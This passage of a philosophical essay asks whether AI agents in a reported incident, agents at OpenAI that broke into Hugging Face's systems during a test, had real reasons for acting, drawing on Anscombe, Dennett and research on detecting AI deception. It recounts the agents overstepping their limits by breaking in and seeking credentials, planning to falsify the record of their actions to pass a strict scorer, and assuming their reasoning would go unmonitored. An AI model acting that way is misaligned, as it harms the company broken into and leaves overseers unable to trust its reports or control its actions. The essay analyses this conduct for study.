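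They also had no mandate to ask how training had produced the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the break-in. A habit that agents had acquired by then might explain some of what they did in July, independently of the reasons they wrote down.

### Habits, roles and beliefs

When Anscombe asks the man at the pump "Why?", she can ask follow-up questions, and he can withdraw his answer if he learns that he was wrong. The investigators could not question the main model. They had recorded reasoning, which is closer to a diary than to an answer. A diary can be more candid, since people may write more freely when they don't expect anyone to read it. The agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not look at it.

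Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to infer a model's beliefs and goals even from detailed records. They focus on deception, but most of the difficulties they describe apply to inferring any reason for acting.

It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation looks better. The agents at OpenAI did respond to what they learned. The one that removed its experiment had estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might do harm in more than 20 per cent, which is hard to explain as a reflex. But other agents joined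 whatever project was under way with little deliberation, so habit is a more plausible explanation for them.

Another difficulty is role-play. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the prompt tells a model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a character in a story might. It seems to have been writing fiction, which is not an attempt to deceive anyone. Some of the messages at OpenAI also sound like fiction. Agents called themselves a "collective", and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. They may have been playing a gang of hackers as well as trying to pass a test.

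Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. When they gave it less plausible roles, such as the secret service agent, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini once they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed its beliefs about what it was. If so, a model's statements in one conversation are a poor guide to its beliefs in another. An agent that had just read hundreds of messages about a strict scorer might have had different beliefs from a copy of the same model that hadn't read them.

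We can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. But we are often unsure what a language model wants as well as what it believes, so many combinations of wants and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues thought agents that act as well as talk might provide clearer evidence, since their actions can contradict what they say. The Hugging Face incident involved such agents. They worked for days towards something, and what most of them did fits what they wrote.

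It is still unclear whether the written reasoning produced the behaviour. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models could not carry out complicated plans without writing them down, but that a chain of thought does not always reflect what drives the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews more recent work suggesting that such reasoning is noisy and sometimes makes a model's performance worse. This casts more doubt on the quality of the reasoning than on its influence, since an agent can still act on a bad reason. OpenAI evidently expects written reasoning to remain informative, because its technical report on the incident includes a plan to monitor chains of thought more (OpenAI).

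### Could the agents have had reasons at all?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. We can predict a chess program's next move more easily by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like. Smith and colleagues go further and say that a system *has* a belief to the extent that treating it as having the belief lets us predict its behaviour.

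On either reading, we can work out why the agents broke in by comparing predictions. If they had wanted only the flags, they should have stopped once they could produce them, but they kept going, as we would expect if they wanted to get past a strict scorer. If that was their reason, an agent that learned there was no strict scorer should submit its flag and lose interest in Hugging Face. Nobody tested this, but it is the right kind of experiment to run on a similar model.

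The intentional stance may not settle every detail. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Similarly, some agents may have wanted "useful records" without there being any fact about whether they wanted them for the solutions or for clues about the scorer. If so, a lack of evidence was not the only reason the investigators had trouble separating these motives.

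Others accept only that the agents acted *as if* they had reasons. Freire and colleagues describe an argument by Andrea Lavazza and co-authors that language models may meet some of the behavioural criteria for legal responsibility, but depend on external inputs and have no will of their own. On this view, the agents behaved like people who wanted to understand the scorer, but the only real purposes belonged to the people who built and tested them. But a person can depend on someone else for a goal and still have a reason for acting, as the hired man does when he pumps poisoned water because the poisoner pays him to. And nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face, so it is hard to explain the break-in by the staff's purposes alone.

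Freire and colleagues also discuss a weaker claim by Attah, who suggests that language models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense because they choose what to say from a system of possible choices. An agent that asked the others for Hugging Face credentials could then have intended its message as a request. But this doesn't tell us what it wanted the credentials for, because having many options is different from having a purpose in choosing one of them.

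Murray Shanahan and co-authors prefer to say that a language model plays a role. We could then ask what the character was doing it for, just as we can ask why Hamlet ran his sword through the curtain, although Hamlet never existed. The answer might be the same as on the intentional stance, that the character wanted to get past the scorer. But an actor playing Hamlet doesn't kill anyone, while these agents really did break into a company's systems. If a person broke into a real house while playing a burglar, we would still want to know his own reason for doing it.

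Some philosophers and scientists deny that language models have the states that reasons require. Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3, a much earlier model, had no communicative intentions because it had no goals in communicating and could not take part in joint activities. The agents at OpenAI divided up work, asked one another for permission and sometimes obeyed a refusal, so his point about joint activities is harder to apply to them. Goddu and colleagues claim more broadly that current language models have no genuine beliefs. If so, the agents had no primary reasons in Davidson's sense, since a primary reason includes a belief. There would then be nothing they broke in for, although we could still explain the break-in by its causes, such as training, impossible tasks and a shared message board.

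Someone who takes this view has to explain why what the agents wrote fits so well with what they did. Capraru raised a similar problem about people's reasons and actions, for which nobody has identified a common cause. For language models, training is an obvious candidate. They learn from a vast amount of text in which people give reasons and then act on them, which could produce both the written reasons and the matching behaviour. That would explain the fit, but it would not show that the agents lacked reasons, since children also learn from other people to give reasons and act on them.
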